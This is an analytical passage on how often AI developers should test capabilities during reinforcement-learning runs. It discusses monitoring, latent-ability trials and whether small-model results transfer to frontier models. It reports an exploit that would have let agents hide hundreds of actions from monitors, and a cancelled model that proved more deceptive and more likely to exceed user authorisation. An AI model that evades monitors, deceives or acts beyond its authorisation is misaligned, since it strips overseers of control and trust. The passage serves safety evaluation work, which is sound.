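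OpenAI monitors behaviour much more often than scheduled tests could. Its system inspects the model's internal activity at every sampled token and passes possible problems to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers. That is about five times the percentage added by running the MATH500 test every three steps, though the two percentages are of different totals.

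Monitoring can catch a dangerous action that a model takes between two tests, but it can't detect an ability that the model has no occasion to use. It can also miss actions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

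Frequent testing has a drawback when developers act on the results. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist discusses a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model. The developer had run the same evaluations on many checkpoints and used the results to guide training, which seems to continue until enough of the tests pass. nostalgebraist argues that the released checkpoint's results are then no longer good evidence of alignment, because this process ensures that it passes.

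The same problem affects capability scores, because using a test's results to choose checkpoints or adjust training fits the model to that test. A developer who tests often therefore needs a second set of problems that is not used for any decisions about the run.

### The case for dense measurement

The argument for testing every few steps is that every substitute, such as tracking compute or relying on the last score, has failed in some case. Large gains have come with almost no compute, data or time, and after long stretches in which the score did not move. A low score does not justify a long wait before the next test either, because two checkpoints with the same score can respond very differently to the same further training. Simple automatic tests every few steps take up a few percent of the run.

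This case is convincing for abilities that a program can score, but much weaker for the abilities that matter most in company frameworks, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. Tests of those abilities are slow, and Anthropic's experience suggests that running them more often makes them worse. A developer can run a quick test often and use it to decide when to run the slow one, as Google's checks partly do. This works only if the abilities that the two tests measure rise together, and general benchmark scores may not change when a narrow skill improves. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on one geometry problem, its biology score rose by 50 points while its mathematics score fell, so a developer who watched only mathematics would have missed the gain.

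Frequent accuracy tests also give little warning on tasks that the model almost never solves. For these tasks, a less frequent test with many attempts per problem is more informative. Sampling 128 answers to each of 100 problems takes about as much compute as four training steps in a run with 768 responses per step, so doing it every 100 steps adds about 4% to the run's compute. If the success rate rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, the expected number of successes in this test rises from about one to thirteen. Ordinary accuracy on the same problems would not show this change.

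### Testing latent ability first

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, a developer can test for that ability before the run starts, using good prompts and a short trial. The resulting score becomes the baseline, and the main run needs few interim tests as long as the model is unlikely to score much higher than that baseline.

This works well for some of the models in these studies. Putting the wind problem in the prompt would have brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B within the 5-point tolerance of its trained score. The 1.5-billion-parameter version needed 60 steps of training, and its score stayed within the tolerance for the rest of the run. A 60-step trial would have taken 3% of the compute of a 2,000-step run.

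Short trials also reveal differences that scores don't show, as they did for Mao's two OLMo-2 checkpoints with equal scores. Because the outcomes of many of those runs depended on chance, a developer would need several trials of each model. Compute need not be an obstacle to running them. The first version of Anthropic's policy set aside 1% of compute for drawing out a model's abilities, though the company later replaced that figure with a more general requirement. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 1% of the pretraining compute would cover more than 700 trials of 60 steps. Extrapolating the weights could extend each trial somewhat, but not reliably beyond the range where extrapolation has been tested.

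OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations first. It said it wanted to assess the model's behaviour, test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. To forecast capability, a trial would also need tasks and rewards similar to those in the planned run.

The approach fails when the model learns something in the main run that it does not learn in the trial. A 60-step trial on problem 13 would have missed the late gain in that run, and no brief trial would have predicted the jump on the robot-sorting puzzles.

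Tests run before a model is deployed can also miss problems nobody thought to look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's existing evaluations had not caught these failures, so it paused access and built new evaluations. These were failures of behaviour, but a fixed set of tests could miss an unexpected capability in the same way.

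### Whether the results transfer to frontier runs

A sceptic can accept every result so far and still reject a three-step interval for a frontier model. The largest jumps come from small base models that often failed to finish their answers, on tests that were partly in their pretraining data and with starting scores that better prompts would have raised. A frontier developer usually starts reinforcement learning from a model that already answers in the right form. Such models have gained much less, and more slowly:

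| Model and training | Rise on MATH500 (points) | Steps | Longest interval for a 5-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, problem 11 | 28.0 | 20 | 3 steps |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random rewards without clipping | 11.0 | 100 | 45 steps |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, wind problem | 7.0 | about 100 | 71 steps |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, wind problem | 1.2 | whole run | no interim test |

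These intervals are upper limits because they use average rates, but they differ greatly between models. The rule allows tests 15 to 24 times as far apart for the two distilled models as for the base model, and it requires no tests during the run for the instruction-tuned model.

The small gains on tuned models partly reflect the choice of test. A model that already scores 73% on MATH500 has little room to improve, and its earlier training covered the same kind of problem. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was also instruction-tuned, but it went from solving nothing in a puzzle language it had never seen to mastering the language almost completely. Its answers had no obvious formatting fault to correct, and contamination was impossible. That experiment is closer to what a frontier developer should worry about, because dangerous abilities are also abilities the starting model lacks or rarely shows. However,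 it tested only one 4-billion-parameter model on an artificial task, with rewards designed to get learning started.

None of the small-budget experiments used a frontier model of 2026, so gains could come faster or slower at that scale. A frontier step may contain many more responses, which makes each update less noisy, while a lower learning rate would slow the change. Larger Qwen models came close to full performance with fewer trained parameters, which suggests that large models may be easier to redirect, but this doesn't show how many steps they need.

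Frontier reinforcement learning can change a model in ways its developer does not want. Less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was more deceptive and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. Developers therefore cannot rely on a predecessor's test results. However, comparing two finished models does not show how fast the change happened, and this comparison concerned behaviour rather than capability.

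The sceptic's objection therefore rules out the three-step figure, but the case against the triggers still stands. One counterexample is enough to show that compute, data or elapsed time can't guarantee a small change in ability, and there are several among the open models. To set an interval, though, the developer needs to know the fastest rise in ability in runs like the one it is planning. Only the developer can measure this, by testing a smaller pilot run at almost every step on the abilities that matter.

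Ten past runs without a sudden jump are still compatible with a jump in up to 31% of runs, by the calculation that Mao and colleagues applied to their failed runs. Until a developer has a longer record, it has to measure capability more often than its past runs would suggest if it wants to stay within a fixed tolerance.
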